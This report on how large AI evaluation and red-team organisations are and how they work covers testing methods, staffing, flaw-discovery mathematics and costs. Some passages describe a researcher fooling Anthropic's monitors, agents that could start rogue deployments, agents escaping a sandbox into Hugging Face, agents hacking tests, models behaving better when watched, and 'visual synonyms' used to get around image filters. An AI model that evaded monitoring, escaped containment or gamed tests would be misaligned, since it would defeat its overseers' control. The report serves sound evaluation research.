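# The size and structure of AI safety evaluation and red-team organisations

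## What AI evaluation organisations do and how large they are

AI evaluation is the planned testing of AI systems to learn what they can do, how they behave and how well their safeguards hold. Developers test their own models before and after release. Government institutes and a small number of outside organisations also test them, mostly with access that developers grant voluntarily. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman, who heads the policy nonprofit Fathom, estimates that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide.

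Demand for outside testing rose abruptly in September 2026. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, pledged to bring independent evaluators into the company, and OpenAI endorsed the idea. Later that month, executives of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House document that includes a promise to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The organisations that would do this work are mostly small nonprofits, and CNBC (2026) described them as still establishing themselves. This demand makes their size a practical question, including whether a few large organisations would do better than many small ones.

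### Evaluation, red-teaming and audit

The simplest evaluations are lists of questions or scenarios that researchers give a model, followed by an analysis of its responses. Some evaluators test for dangerous abilities, such as skill in hacking or virology. Others look for bad behaviour, such as lying to a user or doing things nobody asked for. A developer that learns its model is very capable in biology might train it to refuse certain requests from the public, and evaluators can then test whether it reliably refuses them.

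In red-teaming, people or programs act as adversaries and try to make a system fail. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. The US National Security Agency brought the practice to computer security in the 1980s, when its red teams attacked classified systems to find weaknesses. Attacks on AI models are often just cleverly worded prompts. Red-teamers working on OpenAI's image generator DALL-E, for instance, found that "visual synonyms" could get past the defences against sexually explicit pictures.

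Majumdar and his co-authors think AI red-teaming has become too narrow, with testers attacking the model and neglecting the data, the product built around the model, the people who operate it and the decision to build it at all. The broader exercise they want would affect team size because it needs lawyers, policy staff and domain specialists as well as engineers.

An audit checks a developer's claims and practices, as well as its models, against a stated standard. The nearest thing in current practice is a written review of a developer's own risk report. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. Its *Updates* lists several such reviews, including reviews of individual sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report.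 Financial auditors check accounts against settled rules, but AI evaluators told NPR that no standards govern how they work with companies or what their reports must include, so the term "audit" is still used loosely. In September 2026 California's governor signed a bill that creates a state registry of AI auditors, which may give the term a stricter meaning.

### Who does the testing

In-house teams are the developer's own employees. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) explain in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* that internal staff usually choose the first areas to test because they see a model first and know how it was made, and that they can work where trade secrets or legal limits keep outsiders away. However, they are not independent of the company's interests. OpenAI's reasons for inviting outsiders include specialist knowledge that its own staff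 lack and fewer conflicts of interest, "real or perceived".

Government institutes employ technical staff. The best known is the UK's AI Security Institute. The United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the European Union has a safety unit within its AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models under the AI Act.

Third-party evaluators take several legal forms. METR is funded mainly by donations and accepts no money from AI companies, but uses free access to their models. Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company with a public purpose written into its charter. The London organisation tests models for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals their developers did not intend. Transluce is a nonprofit research group. Vals AI is a for-profit startup that builds tests of how models perform on industry-specific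 tasks. Some third-party staff now work inside AI developers as embedded evaluators. Anthropic has announced such an arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture, and Apollo Research has announced one with OpenAI.

### One assessment from start to finish

METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, an unusually broad assessment, in May 2026. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) clearly describes the stages of that assessment.

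An evaluation starts with an agreement on scope and access. For example, METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside the leading companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It split the problem into what agents could do, whether they would attempt harmful actions, and whether safeguards would stop them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information, including how the companies themselves used those models.

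Most assessments are narrower and more hurried. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), part of a comparison of companies' safety practices, describes one in which the UK institute received an early snapshot of an Anthropic model on 22 September 2025 and looked for problems such as self-preservation. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biology skills, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the company's Astra model before release, but it got four and had to cut the scope of its work. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers said that they also share one connection to the model with other testers and quickly hit its usage limits, a problem that extra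 staff would not have helped much with.

For the tasks, METR used four of its own benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) and two from elsewhere. One of these, MirrorCode, requires an agent to recreate a complex program without seeing the original source code. METR also added eight open-ended challenges, ranging from hacking its own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight.

Good evaluation tasks become less useful as models improve, and replacements can be expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a harder cybersecurity benchmark. To build it responsibly, his team would have to buy details of unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, and would be bidding against governments.

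Evaluators then try to draw out the model's full ability, a step called elicitation. A model can fail a task because it lacks the skill, but also because it refused or had poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little time. An evaluator who stops at the first failure may therefore call a dangerous model safe. To deal with refusals, OpenAI gives some outside testers in cybersecurity and biology versions of the model both with and without safety mitigations, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. It also lets several organisations read the model's written reasoning. Testing a model without its later rounds of training does not solve the problem, because Ahmad and colleagues note that such a model is harder to use and generally does not show all it could do.

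Running the tests is partly a computing job. METR has built and released Hawk, a platform that others can also use to run evaluations in the cloud at large scale. Apollo Research has advertised for an engineer to run evaluation campaigns every couple of weeks on models from the major developers. Other parts of the work still depend on one skilled person. For the risk report, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI agent, and disabled or fooled the existing monitoring software with modest effort. METR noted that Anthropic's monitors would have caught the attack almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, and that current models do most of their hard thinking in readable text.

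Evaluators then need to check the raw scores. When METR examined runs that looked like successes on long tasks, it found that the agent had cheated in some of them, for example by hacking the test. The UK institute checked its Anthropic results by ablation, which means changing key features of the test environment to see whether the behaviour persists. Outside testers also sent Anthropic summaries of their first findings so that the company could try to reproduce them. None of these checks fully deals with models that behave better when they detect a test. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that when a model detects that it is being observed, evaluators have to guess how it would act elsewhere.

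The last step is reporting the results. METR published a long report, which concluded that agents plausibly had the means and the motive to start a small rogue deployment in early 2026, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company. Developers often mention outside results only briefly, in the "system card" that accompanies a new model, and give few details of how the testers reached them.

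### Staffing a red-team campaign

Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI chooses outside testers. OpenAI first decides which risks matter for the model, then recruits people with relevant expertise. For GPT-4 it prioritised the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and autonomous and power-seeking behaviour. For DALL-E 3 it focused more on misleading images, bias and representation. Recruits may be individual experts, academic groups or specialist red-teaming firms, and OpenAI also considers their location, languages, age, gender and education.

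The company then chooses which version of the model the testers will see and writes their instructions. The instructions are open-ended for discovering new risks and more rigid for testing a known one. Each tester records the prompts and the model's outputs, names the type of problem and usually rates its severity.

After external testing ends, OpenAI's staff sort the red-teamers' examples against company policy, which sometimes requires writing a new policy. They also turn the best examples into tests that are easy to repeat. For DALL-E 3, they had GPT-4 generate many more prompts like the red-teamers' and used a GPT-4 classifier to check whether the system refused or safely rewrote the requests that broke the rules.

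The size of a permanent team is a poor guide to how many people test a model, because a developer can keep a small core staff and bring in dozens of specialists for a few weeks. METR also has research collaborators, specialist partners and contractors besides its regular employees.

### Headcounts and budgets

METR has the best-documented staff numbers. TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* reported that it had 20 employees soon after it became independent in December 2023. Business Standard, citing Business Insider, reported that it had around 35 by mid-2026 and was struggling to hire. CNBC reported fewer than 50 full-time staff in October. METR's website lists 25 technical and seven operations staff, not counting leadership and policy.

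The UK's AI Security Institute is much larger. It says it has more than 100 technical staff, about four times METR's number, plus policy, operations and strategy teams. It also claims to be the largest and best-funded team in the world working on advanced AI risks, but this claim comes from its recruitment notice, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, so it deserves some caution.

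| Organisation | Staff | Money | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | About 35 (mid-2026); under 50 full-time (October 2026) | $13.6 million in contributions (2024); about $71 million in commitments (six months to August 2026) | Business Standard; CNBC |
| Apollo Research | Missing | Missing | |
| Transluce | Missing | Missing | |
| Vals AI | From 8 to about 30 (during 2026) | $40 million funding round (August 2026) | CNBC |
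| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff (undated); total missing | Missing | AI Security Institute |
| US CAISI | Missing | Missing | |
| EU AI Office, safety unit | Missing | Missing | |
| In-house teams at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Missing | Missing | |

"Missing" does not mean that an organisation keeps its figure secret. The sums of money also measure different things. METR's $13.6 million is what donors gave in one year, while its $71 million is pledged money that it may spend over a longer period. Vals AI's $40 million is capital from investors. None of these is a running cost, so dividing any of them by the number of staff would give a misleading cost per evaluator. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) gives a better hint of its planned spending, telling donors that each of its main lines of work could make good use of about $5 million in 2026.

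Although the figures are incomplete, the leading developers employ thousands of people, while the best-known independent evaluator has fewer than 50.

### What "effective" could mean

Whether a bigger team is better depends on what it is meant to achieve. The simplest measure is the number of flaws it finds. METR's recent work gives a rough idea of what very small teams can do. One person found several new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's monitoring in three weeks. A METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, found a number of new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring in the same time. But a count is easy to inflate, because a tester can report ten variants of one attack as ten flaws. Majumdar and colleagues warn against treating red-teaming as a hunt for as many "gotcha" moments as possible.

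Rating findings by severity partly corrects for the limits of counting them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one team finds 40 ways to obtain mildly offensive text while another finds a single way to switch off a monitoring system. The first team scores 40 times higher by count, but most developers would rather have the second team's finding. Severity ratings are judgements, however. OpenAI's red-teamers typically rate risk on a scale such as low, medium or high, and Ahmad and colleagues expect rating risk to require more expertise as models become more sophisticated.

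Speed matters because a finding is more useful before a release than after it. Some evaluators want findings even earlier. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, argues that a capable model with bad aims could already do harm during training or internal testing, so a team that reports just before launch may be too late.

Evaluators also issue warnings, but their accuracy is generally hard to judge because a developer that heeds a warning may prevent the event it predicted. METR wrote in its risk report that sturdier rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible within months. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Hundreds of agents eventually took part. This is consistent with METR's warning, but it is only one case, and METR was writing about agents that companies use internally,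 not agents under test.

The last measure of an evaluator is what the developer changes in response to its work. After red-teamers got past DALL-E's defences with visual synonyms, OpenAI strengthened the defences before it deployed the system. Majumdar and colleagues consider this step essential. They say a company should track, rank and fix each problem, then check that the fix works and has not caused a new problem, or else the exercise is only for show. The measure is unfair to evaluators in one respect, since a company can ignore an excellent team's findings.

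A larger team may improve on one of these measures but not another. Forty more testers, for example, might find many more minor flaws but give no better warnings. None of the studies named so far directly measures the best size for an AI evaluation organisation. Ahmad and colleagues do not say how many testers OpenAI recruits, and the press reports on METR and Vals AI give headcounts without results to compare them with. A proper test would have teams of different sizes examine the same model with equal time and access, then compare the flaws they listed with those that came to light later. Evaluators seldom work under such conditions because each depends on the access a company is willing to give. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, who chairs an industry group for evaluators, told NPR that transparency in the field is "quite poor overall right now".

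## How many flaws each added tester finds

When a second tester examines a system, they repeat some of the flaws the first tester reported. A third tester usually repeats even more. How quickly the number of new flaws falls with each added tester affects how many people an organisation should assign to one assessment. Much of the arithmetic for this comes from usability testing, which looks for features of a product that confuse its users or slow them down.

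### The discovery curve

Suppose that any one tester has a probability p of finding a certain flaw, and so a probability of 1 − p of missing it. If the testers work independently, the probability that two of them both miss it is (1 − p) × (1 − p), and the probability that all n of them miss it is (1 − p)^n. The probability that at least one of them finds it is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is the same for every flaw, this is also the share of flaws that the team can expect to find. Plotting it against n gives the discovery curve. With p = 0.3, one tester finds 30% of the flaws, two find 51%, three find 66%, four find 76% and five find 83%. Each new tester adds 70% as much as the one before, so the second adds 21 percentage points and the fifth adds 7.

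In *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, Nielsen and Landauer (1993) fitted this curve to 11 studies of computer and telephone interfaces. In some studies, an experimenter watched for difficulties as ordinary users tried the system, and in the others, evaluators inspected the interface using a list of usability principles. The curve fitted most of the data very well, and the average p was 0.31. At that value, five testers would find about 84% of the problems, which is the source of the popular rule that "five testers are enough", and 15 would find more than 99%.

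However, p varied a lot between the studies. For an office suite, it was only 0.12, so five testers would have found less than half of the problems. Three groups of evaluators inspected the same telephone banking system, and their values of p were 0.21 for people without usability training, 0.38 for usability specialists and 0.58 for usability specialists who also knew that kind of interface. By the formula, three evaluators from the last group would find 93% of the problems, about as many as 11 untrained evaluators would. An organisation that can hire three people who know both AI testing and virology may therefore do better on a virology assessment than one that hires ten generalists.

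### Why five testers are often too few

The rule of five depends on every flaw being about equally easy to find. MeasuringU's *Will Five Users Really Find 85% Of All Usability Problems?* explains that five users reveal 85% of only the problems that affect at least 31% of users and arise in the tasks that the testers set. Five users will probably miss a problem that affects one user in 50.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose a system has 100 flaws. Each tester has a 0.3 probability of finding any given one of the 80 easy flaws, and a 0.02 probability for any given one of the 20 hard flaws. The table shows how many flaws a team can expect to find. Its last column shows the prediction if the average probability, 0.244, is used for every flaw.

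| Testers | Easy flaws found (of 80) | Hard flaws found (of 20) | Total found | Total predicted from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 0 | 24 | 24 |
| 5 | 67 | 2 | 68 | 75 |
| 10 | 78 | 4 | 81 | 94 |
| 20 | 80 | 7 | 87 | Nearly 100 |
| 50 | 80 | 13 | 93 | 100 |
| 100 | 80 | 17 | 97 | 100 |

(Rounded figures may not add up exactly.)

Five testers find about 68 flaws. Twenty find about 87, mostly by catching the remaining easy ones. The next 30 testers find only about six more, almost all of them hard. A team of 100 still misses about three hard flaws.

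The average is misleading because easy flaws raise it without making the hard ones easier to find. After the first few testers have reported an easy flaw, later testers keep finding it. A manager who estimated p from the first few testers would expect 20 testers to find nearly all 100 flaws, but they would miss 13.

Real data often look like this. In the office suite study, 15 users revealed 145 problems, but 76 affected only one user each, and Nielsen and Landauer thought that more users would have revealed more problems. Law and Hvannberg (2004) had similar results from 17 independent usability inspections, in which nearly half of the 88 problems turned up only once. A curve with a single p gives an estimate of 11 inspections to find 80% of all the problems, while a model that lets p vary from problem to problem gives 56, with a 90% confidence interval from 37 to 165. The interval is too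 wide to be much use for planning, although it makes five look far too low.

### When another tester is worth the cost

An organisation should in principle keep adding testers until the next one would cost more than their new findings are worth. If there are N flaws, each worth v to find, and each tester has a probability p of finding any given flaw, then after n testers the next one's new findings are worth N × p × (1 − p)^n × v on average.

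Nielsen and Landauer calculated the best number of evaluators for software projects of different sizes, using 1993 dollars and their average values of 41 problems and p = 0.31. For a medium-large project, where they assumed that finding a problem was worth $15,000 and each evaluator cost $600, the best number was 16. For a small project, where a problem was worth $1,000, it was nine. For a very large one, where a problem was worth $200,000 and evaluators cost twice as much, it was 21. The best number grew much more slowly than the value of finding a problem because each added evaluator found 31% of the remaining problems, which soon left almost none to find.

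This is reassuring for small organisations, but it again depends on there being few hard flaws. In the illustrative case above, the 51st tester would find about 0.15 new flaws on average, worth about $2,200 at $15,000 a flaw. Nielsen and Landauer assumed that an evaluator costs $600, so a team of 50 would still be too small.

The best team size therefore depends heavily on how dangerous the hard flaws are. Nielsen and Landauer mention earlier studies in which severe usability problems were easier to find than minor ones. It would be risky to assume the same about AI models. A developer has probably fixed many of the obvious dangerous failures before outside evaluators see its model, so those that remain may be both severe and hard to find.

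A team can also spread its testing over several versions of a product. Nielsen and Landauer recommended testing early versions less thoroughly, because repairs often introduce new problems. In their medium-large example, the ratio of benefits to costs was highest at about four evaluators per version, or about eight if each new version cost an extra $20,000. AI developers also retrain and change models between tests, so 20 testers might achieve more as four groups of five on successive versions than as one group of 20 on the first. A small group would be less suitable for the version that the developer intends to release, because no later group would test it before release.

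### Estimating how many flaws remain

A team rarely knows how many flaws a system has, so it cannot directly tell what share of them it has found. It can estimate this from how many flaws different testers find in common. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch and mark some fish in a lake, release them, then catch more and count how many are marked.

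Suppose, with invented numbers, that one tester finds 30 flaws and a second tester, working separately, finds 24, with 12 flaws on both lists. The second tester has found 12 of the first tester's 30 flaws, or 40%. If the second tester also found about 40% of the flaws the first one missed, then 24 is about 40% of all the flaws, so the total is about 60. Together the testers have found 42 different flaws, so about 18 remain. In general, the estimated total is the size of the first list times the size of the second, divided by the number of flaws on both.

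Nielsen and Landauer give an equivalent formula that uses the average number of problems found by one person and by a pair. They fit the whole curve when there are three or more testers. They also compared early estimates with the number of problems each study eventually found, and the standard deviation was 21% with four testers, 9% with six and 5% with ten. They considered the estimates reasonably tight with about six or more testers, although overall the method slightly underestimated the number of problems.

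Hard flaws make the underestimate worse. In the illustrative case of 80 easy and 20 hard flaws, each tester finds about 24 flaws and any two testers have about seven in common. The formula then gives a total of about 83, so a manager would think the system had hardly any flaws besides the easy ones. The estimate also comes out too low when two testers have the same training or try the same ideas, because their lists overlap more than those of independent testers would. A capture-recapture estimate is therefore usually better treated as a minimum. More elaborate versions allow some animals, or flaws, to be harder to catch than others, but these need more data.

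The method also requires testers to duplicate some of each other's work. If one person tests only biology and another tests only hacking, their lists of flaws will probably not overlap, and the formula cannot give an answer. A small organisation might reasonably prefer to cover each subject once, even though it would then not know how much it had missed.

In AI testing, it can be hard to tell whether two reports describe the same flaw. Software testers who trace a crash to the same line of code have clearly found the same bug, but red-teamers who get a forbidden answer with differently worded prompts may have found one weakness or two. If the team counts one weakness as two, it will underestimate the overlap between testers and overestimate how many flaws remain.

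### What larger crowds find

Bug bounty programmes, in which companies pay outside researchers for reporting security flaws, provide useful evidence on larger groups. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 public programmes on the HackerOne website. They found that the number of rewarded bug reports rose as the number of researchers to the power of 1.10, so a programme with twice as many researchers had about 2.1 times as many rewarded reports.

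This result need not contradict the discovery curve, on which each new tester finds less than the one before, because Maillart and his co-authors compared different programmes and did not add researchers to one fixed piece of software. A large company with a complicated website probably attracts more researchers and also has more bugs. Websites also change, and new code brings new bugs. The data came from rewards paid, so people who searched and found nothing are probably missing from them. The result is good evidence that large crowds can keep finding bugs in large, changing systems, but not that doubling the staff of an AI evaluator would more than double its findings.

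Within one programme, an individual researcher's probability of finding another bug fell steeply with each success. By the fitted formula, a researcher's tenth bug was about 70 times less likely than the first. Later bugs earned higher rewards, but not enough to make up for the falling chance of finding one. Researchers therefore did better by moving to other programmes, and many did. Each new programme launched in a given month was associated with roughly one to two fewer reports to each existing programme. Most programmes received the majority of their reports soon after launch.

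Maillart and colleagues think that each researcher has particular skills and ways of thinking, finds the bugs that suit them, and then finds few more. They recommend that companies focus on recruiting new researchers rather than keeping those who have already done well. They criticise Uber for using its bounty programme to identify and hire the best researchers, since this could discourage everyone else.

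This supports AI evaluators keeping a permanent core team and bringing in different specialists for short periods, as OpenAI does in its red-team campaigns. It is a weaker argument against permanent staff than it may appear, because bounty hunters mostly find and report bugs, whereas an evaluator's staff also build tests, maintain computing systems and negotiate access, and get better at this work with practice. Staff also move from one model to the next, which gives them some of the fresh material that bounty hunters get by changing programmes.

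Most exercises in which people red-team AI systems have been small. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 of them. Among those with suitable information on the number of participants, fifteen had fewer than 100, three had between 100 and 999, and one had 1,000 or more.

The middle group includes an early exercise by Ganguli and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic, who recruited 324 crowdworkers. The workers produced about 39,000 attacks on language models of several sizes and with different kinds of safety training. They rated each attack's success on a scale, so there is no simple count of successes. The models are now several generations out of date, and the exercise is mainly of interest as an example of how many people a developer could organise when red-teaming language models was new.

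The largest exercise was a public competition run by Zou and colleagues (2025). Participants attacked 22 AI agents in 44 realistic situations, such as ones where an agent could access private data or spend money. They made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 60,000 of these caused an agent to break its rules. Zou and colleagues then turned the results into a benchmark and tested 19 models on it. Nearly all of them broke the rules for most of the behaviours tested within 10 to 100 attempts.

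This suggests that a few competent testers with enough attempts could have shown that those agents could fail, so evaluators did not need 1,000 people for that. A crowd can find a greater variety of failures, which the developer can use to repair the system and build tests for the next one. However, many of the 60,000 successes were probably variations on the same weaknesses, so we can infer little from that number about how many separate flaws the participants found.

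### Why success rates are hard to compare

About 3% of the attempts in the large competition succeeded. Comparing this rate with the rate in a smaller exercise is usually not a sound way to judge which crowd was better or which system was safer.

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined how researchers calculate attack success rates, meaning the share of attacks that a judge counts as successful. They found that the term often refers to the share of goals achieved, whatever the number of attempts at each goal. In one published comparison, researchers reported a success rate of 89% for their own method, with 392 attempts at each goal, and 31% for an older method, with one attempt at each. If a single attempt has a 1% chance of working, 392 independent attempts have a 98% chance of producing at least one success. The discovery curve therefore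 applies to attempts as well as testers, and a team of 50 may report a higher success rate than a team of five only because it made more attempts.

Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed 160 requests that another study had treated as harmful and found that a model could answer many of them without breaking any reasonable policy. Some asked how adult websites make money. Of ten requests about political activities, one clearly broke OpenAI's rules, seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. So a high success rate on these requests does not show that a system is dangerous.

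Judges also make different mistakes with different systems. Chouldechova and her co-authors give a hypothetical case of two systems that both fail half the time. An automated judge correctly judges 80% of the answers from each system, but it tends to miss failures in one and raise false alarms about the other. The measured attack success rates are 46% and 60%, a difference caused entirely by the judge's errors.

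Instructions to testers can also change the result. Feffer and co-authors wrote 45 versions of red-teaming instructions, based on five that organisations had used with human testers. They gave each version to the same automated attacker and tried the resulting attacks on five models. Attacks succeeded about 22% of the time when the instructions included examples and about 14% when they did not. The success rate was 15% when the instructions defined the harm in question and 19% when they left it undefined. Changing the type of harm altered the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, close to the 1.31 for changing the model.

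The attacker was a program, so human red-teamers may react differently to the same wording. The original instructions, which included the examples and definitions, also differed in other ways, so the examples and definitions may not have caused the difference in results. Still, Feffer and colleagues sensibly argue that exercises with different instructions are not comparable and that organisers should publish what they told the testers.

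Instructions also affect how much added testers help. If an organiser tells 200 testers to look for offensive language, they will probably find a lot of it and very little about hacking. Another 200 testers with the same instructions would not help much. The formula for the discovery curve assumes that every flaw has some chance of being found, but instructions can reduce that chance to almost zero for all the testers at once.

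### How coordination limits the size of one team

The discovery curve does not include the time testers spend coordinating with each other. A team of n people has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, because each person can talk to n − 1 others and counting this way includes each pair twice. Five people form 10 pairs, 10 form 45, 20 form 190 and 50 form 1,225. Doubling the team roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

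Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of a large operating system at IBM in the 1960s, used this formula in his book *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). He is best known for the claim that adding people to a late software project makes it later, because experienced staff have to stop work to train the newcomers, managers have to divide up the work again, and everyone has more people to keep informed. Brooks also observed that some tasks cannot be divided, so extra staff do not speed them up.

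As an illustration with an invented figure, suppose each tester loses 1% of their working time to keeping up with each colleague on the team. A team of 20 then does the work of about 16 people who don't lose this time, and a team of 50 does the work of about 26. Beyond about 50, adding people reduces the total, and a team of 80 gets only as much done as a team of 21.

Large organisations greatly reduce the number of links between people by dividing them into groups whose leaders talk to each other. But information then has to pass through more people, and some of it gets lost or delayed. Distance can add to the delay. When separate teams in different places develop software together, inspecting it can take much longer in calendar time, according to *Reducing inspection interval in large-scale software development* (2002). Such a delay would be a serious problem for an AI evaluator with only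 five days of access to a model.

Brooks's argument applies more strongly to testing when testers depend more on each other. Programmers working on the same system must make their parts fit together. Red-teamers can often work alone and send their results to the organisers, so a crowd of 1,000 may need only 1,000 links to the organisers instead of about half a million among themselves. Working alone also keeps testers from copying each other's ideas, so their searches stay independent, as the discovery curve assumes. Building a difficult test environment or writing a joint risk report is much more like programming. An evaluator could therefore reasonably use a large crowd to search for flaws and a small team for almost everything else.

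### The cost of judging what testers report

Testers in a crowd may not need to coordinate with each other, but somebody still has to read their reports. In the illustrative case of 100 flaws, each tester reports about 24, so five testers send in about 120 reports covering 68 different flaws. Twenty testers send in about 490 reports on 87 flaws, and 50 send in about 1,220 on 93. The last 30 testers add more than 700 reports but only six new flaws, or about 120 reports for each new flaw. If it takes 15 minutes to judge a report, each new flaw takes about 30 hours of a reviewer's time, on top of the cost of the testers.

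Reviewers would probably recognise many duplicates faster than that, but real submissions also include mistakes and things that are not flaws. Maillart and his co-authors mention that bounty programmes sometimes receive more reports than they can handle, and suggest that companies lower their rewards during such periods to slow submissions.

*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to apply the bounty model to AI during the second generative red-team event at DEF CON, a large hacking conference. In August 2024, 495 hackers looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. Participants had to show not only that the model gave a bad answer but that its documentation needed to change, for instance because it failed to mention a hazard. A panel from the institute's own safety programme judged the submissions, and successful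 participants received cash.

This demanding standard makes each accepted report more useful than a single shocking output, but it also means that the number of qualified judges limits how many participants an event can use. A report about biology may need a biologist to judge it, and organisers often want the same specialists as testers. Hiring more red-teamers without hiring anyone to read their reports may just lengthen the review queue.

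An automated judge can reduce the amount of reviewing people have to do. Feffer and colleagues used a language model to classify more than 20,000 responses, which they considered too many to review by hand. This brings back the problem of judges making different mistakes with different systems, and people still have to check a sample of the verdicts.

### An experiment with teams of one, two and four

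Studies that compare teams of different sizes on the same kind of work are rare. One of the best comes from software engineering and concerns code inspection, in which reviewers read part of a program to find defects for the author to repair. Porter, Siy and Votta (1995) noted in *A Review of Software Inspections* that everybody agreed inspections worked, but that their economics were uncertain.

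By then Porter and Siy, of the University of Maryland, were running an experiment on this question with Toman and Votta of AT&T Bell Laboratories. *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) describes how professional developers inspected a commercial product they were building. The results are therefore more convincing than those of an exercise with students and a made-up program, but the researchers had to avoid delaying or damaging a real project.

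For each inspection, the researchers chose at random whether one team or two would inspect the code, and whether a team would have one, two or four reviewers. They drew the reviewers at random from a pool of 11 experienced developers. When there were two teams, the code's author sometimes had to repair the defects found by the first team before the second began. Without random assignment, managers might have given the largest teams to the worst code, which would have made large teams look better at finding defects than they were.

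Porter, Siy and colleagues (1994) said in a preliminary report that they would measure the elapsed time of each inspection and the number of defects detected. Elapsed time matters because developers may have to wait for an inspection to finish before continuing, and a meeting of four busy people is harder to arrange than a meeting of two.

Neither team size nor the number of teams made a statistically significant difference to how effectively reviewers detected defects, but some combinations of the two made inspections take much longer. A project manager could therefore have used smaller teams and saved many hours of reading, probably without missing many more defects.

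This result doesn't match the discovery curve. With p = 0.3, one reviewer should find 30% of the defects, two should find 51% and four should find 76%. Perhaps the reviewers mostly noticed the same defects, so the third and fourth added little. Reviewers in a team of four may also have read less carefully because they expected someone else to catch what they missed. Or team size may have had a real effect that did not reach statistical significance. Some pieces of code have many more defects than others, and some reviewers are much better than others, so an experiment needs many inspections to detect a difference between team sizes.

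Code inspection resembles some parts of AI evaluation quite closely. When METR reviews a section of a developer's risk report, a few skilled people look for errors in the same limited material. Reviewing a test's design or a monitoring system's code is similar. For such work, the experiment is a good reason to start with one or two reviewers and to ask for evidence before paying for four.

Searching a whole AI model for dangerous behaviour differs from reviewing code. A reviewer can read all of a short program, and the code doesn't change, but nobody can try every prompt, and a model may give different answers to the same one. Four reviewers of a short program will inevitably read many of the same lines, while four red-teamers can work on separate areas, such as biology, hacking, deception and fraud. Code reviewers also usually agree on what a defect is, and the programmer is not trying to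 hide any from them. An AI model may behave better when it detects a test, so evaluators may need several different approaches to the same question. The experiment is therefore much better evidence about how many people should review one document or program than about how many an evaluation organisation should employ.

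## Fixed costs and the smallest workable organisation

An evaluator has to spend a lot of money before it tests its first model. It needs tasks, a record of how well people do on them, computers to run them on, security that developers will accept and contracts that give it access. Most of these cost about the same whether the organisation assesses two models a year or twenty. A very small organisation can therefore be an expensive way to get a model tested, even if its testers are excellent.

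### What an evaluator needs before the first test

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes a suite of 170 tasks that METR used to compare models with people. Of these, 97 came from HCAST, a set of problems in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning that take people between a minute and 30 hours. Seven came from RE-Bench, which gives an engineer eight hours for a task such as making a training program run faster. The other 66 were tiny tasks, such as choosing the file most likely to contain a password. Each task needed instructions and a way to score the answer automatically, and METR had people complete every task at least once to confirm it was possible.

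The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses language models to mark answers to open-ended questions, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. But subject experts first have to write a marking guide, and the institute then needs human marks to calibrate the automatic ones.

A model's score also means little without a human baseline, which measures how well skilled people do on the same task. For HCAST and RE-Bench, METR paid contractors who averaged about five years of relevant experience. They worked in the same computing environment as the AI agents, and METR recorded their screens and voices to prevent cheating. They earned bonuses for good results and, on HCAST, for finishing faster than others.

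The whole suite drew on more than 800 human attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. HCAST and RE-Bench accounted for 558 of the attempts and nearly all of the hours, because the tiny tasks took only seconds each. Of the 558 attempts, 286 succeeded, so METR paid for about nine hours of work per success. At an illustrative $100 an hour, all the attempts would cost about $250,000, excluding bonuses, recruitment and the time of the staff who checked the recordings.

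Longer tasks cost much more. If an evaluator wants k successful attempts at a task that takes L hours, and a share s of attempts succeed, it has to pay for about k × L / s hours. With three successes per task and half of all attempts succeeding, an eight-hour task needs 48 hours of paid work and a 40-hour task needs 240. A hundred 40-hour tasks would need 24,000 hours, over nine times METR's total, and cost $2.4 million at the same illustrative rate. The cost would be lower if people who fail give up early, and higher if fewer than half of attempts succeed, as was often the case with METR's longer tasks.

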